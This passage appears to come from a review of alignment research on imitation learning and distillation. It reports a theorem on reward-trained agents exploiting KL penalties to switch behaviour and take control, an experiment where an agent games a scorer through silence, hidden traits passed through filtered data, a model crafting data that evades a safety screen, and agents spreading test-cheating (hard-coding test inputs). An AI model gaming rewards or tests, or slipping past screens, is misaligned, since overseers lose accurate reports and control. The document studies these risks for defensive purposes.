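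Cohen described how a safe predictor could support abilities beyond those of any human. Intelligent action can be divided into predicting what would happen and planning what to do. If the predictor is faithful, it can be combined with an ideal planner, which examines every possible sequence of actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. This leaves no room for hidden agents in the planning. But the planner would pursue exactly the goal its designers wrote down, even if they got it wrong, and imitation was meant to avoid that danger.

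### Why staying close to an imitator gives weak protection

Developers often try to combine the two approaches by penalizing a reward-trained model for departing from its purely predictive version. They usually measure the departure by KL divergence, the average evidence an observer would get from the text that the reward-trained model wrote it rather than the predictive one. Christiano's preferred form of distillation, which trains a model to earn the overseer's approval, could also use such a penalty.

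Cohen and colleagues found a mismatch between this penalty and what imitators learn. Training teaches an imitator to give a reasonable probability to whatever the overseer does, but not to rule out everything the overseer would never do. Suppose the overseer would never approve a certain program, but an imitator trained on a limited number of answers puts the chance of approval at 1 in 1,024. A model that always approves the program diverges from the imitator by only 10 bits, even though it diverges infinitely from the overseer.

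Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent could exploit this in a new situation. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the overseer's past answers. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some specific event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts whatever earns a near-maximal reward.
2. The variant needs extra instructions to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. Suppose these take 40 bits. Its prior weight is then 2^(−40) times that of the original.
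3. Until the event happens, both hypotheses predict the same answers, so Bayes' rule preserves this ratio.
4. When the event happens, the agent starts to act as the variants predict. The imitator already gives this behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−40), so the total departure is at most 40 bits, however long the behaviour lasts.

An imitator that sampled its behaviour at random would follow these variants about once in a trillion times. Reward training makes them dangerous because it selects whatever behaviour scores well and can make an unlikely behaviour certain. Unlike captured hypotheses, the variants contain no simulated agents, and their programs must specify when to switch.

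More training data helps little, because the limit does not depend on how much data the imitator has seen. A longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the record's length. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

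### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They had one copy write a student's side of a conversation and used reinforcement learning to train an agent to write the teacher's side. A separate program scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive they sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

The agent had a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) on how far it could depart from ordinary Mixtral over the whole conversation. A limit of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that Mixtral would do about once in 22,000 conversations. With a limit of 20 nats, it can always do something that Mixtral would do about once in 485 million.

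With the higher limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. It used most of its limit in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also gave continued silence a high probability, so the agent could stay silent while using almost none of its remaining limit. With the lower limit, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success.

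The researchers used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare the conversations. It rated ordinary Mixtral above the agent with the lower limit 84.7% of the time, and above the agent with the higher limit 88.7%. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agents were silent for at least as large a share of the time, although the average departure per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total departure, not the average per token.

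This experiment is good evidence that a predictive model allows simple behaviour that people would rarely show, and that reward training can find it. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's most worrying application, in which an agent waits for a new event and then takes control. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded, so the experiment did not test whether the best strategies are generally simple. Mixtral and the training method were also too weak to produce the full failure.

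Cohen's cautious imitator, which queries the overseer when its hypotheses disagree, would close this gap in theory. As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis under consideration, an agent that stays within a given distance of the imitator also stays within that distance of the overseer. With any finite limit on this distance, the agent can't take an action that the overseer would never take. Sometimes no action will fit within the limit, and the agent has to ask for help.

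Nobody knew how to build a practical version when the paper appeared. Ordinary language models learn to predict well on average, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no leading model trained to be cautious in this way. They called for a major industry effort to produce one. They expected such a model to be decently superhuman and to avoid catastrophe, but not to perform as well as the best less restricted systems.

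### Traits that pass through correct answers

Trained networks can also pass faults to one another, which matters for iterated amplification because each model learns from answers that the previous model helped produce. The experiments described below involve ordinary faults with known sources, such as a prompt or a flawed test, and were not designed to find agents inside a predictor's hypotheses.

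In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines it further. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove every response that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says the cat, although it never saw the instruction or any text about animals. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a smaller open model.

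This can happen even when the numbers are not in the training data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models with a favourite animal write out solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer or a mention of the animal. In five open models, ordinary training on the remaining solutions raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 percentage points, and by 13.3 points in the most affected model.

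Checking the final answers for correctness would have revealed nothing wrong with this data, because the trait passed through the teacher's choices among acceptable ways to write a solution. In iterated amplification, the overseer might similarly approve every answer from the current model while the next model picks up a preference that isn't stated in any of those answers.

Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced the effect by applying a KL penalty for departing from the original model early in training, then gradually relaxing it. The average rise shrank to 0.85 points, and the students' gains in mathematics were almost as large as before (22.2 points instead of 23.0). The penalty helped because the original model did not have the unwanted trait, so it would help less if the original model were already captured.

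Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the network (a common way to save computation, called LoRA), but not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended heavily on context. In one test, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when it received the same background instructions as in training, but only 12.9% of the time without them, compared with an original rate of 8.9%.

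*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studied teacher models whose behaviour was changed by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. The student models always learned this pattern, even when they did not display the teacher's trait. So asking a model a few questions about its preferences may not reveal everything it has inherited.

Subliminal learning is most reliable when the teacher and student start from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that a broad range of questions can carry a trait between different models. This dependence on the starting model fits Hubinger's emphasis on where training begins. Since networks with a common origin are more likely to pick up the same hidden trait, designers have a reason to build a group of networks from different base models.

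Screening out harmful training data before distillation may not stop agents in a captured hypothesis, even if the screen works against accidental faults, because these agents would be trying to get past the designers' checks. In a test at Anthropic, described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked the company's Claude model to write data that would pass a safety screen but make a small research model misaligned, and Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the screen, and developers also use other defences.

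### Cheating that spreads between agents

Faults can spread without further training when models read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of which used the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited writing code for specific test inputs and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code for specific test inputs to pass the faulty test.

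When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In one of Vaid's experiments, cheats spread even after they were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that passes the test. This suggests that designers of an imitator should keep rejected answers out of the material that later calls can read, not just mark them as wrong. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats would stop the spread.

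Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was only 12%. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

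Cheating carried over to new problems more strongly within a single conversation than through notes passed to a fresh agent. Within a conversation, of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent had only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each call afresh, as HCH does, may therefore remove much of this influence.

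Distillation lets a bad answer spread further, because the model trained on it is then used at every position in the tree. Vaid's agents had fixed parameters, and it is still an open question whether an accepted cheat causes lasting misalignment once it enters a training set.
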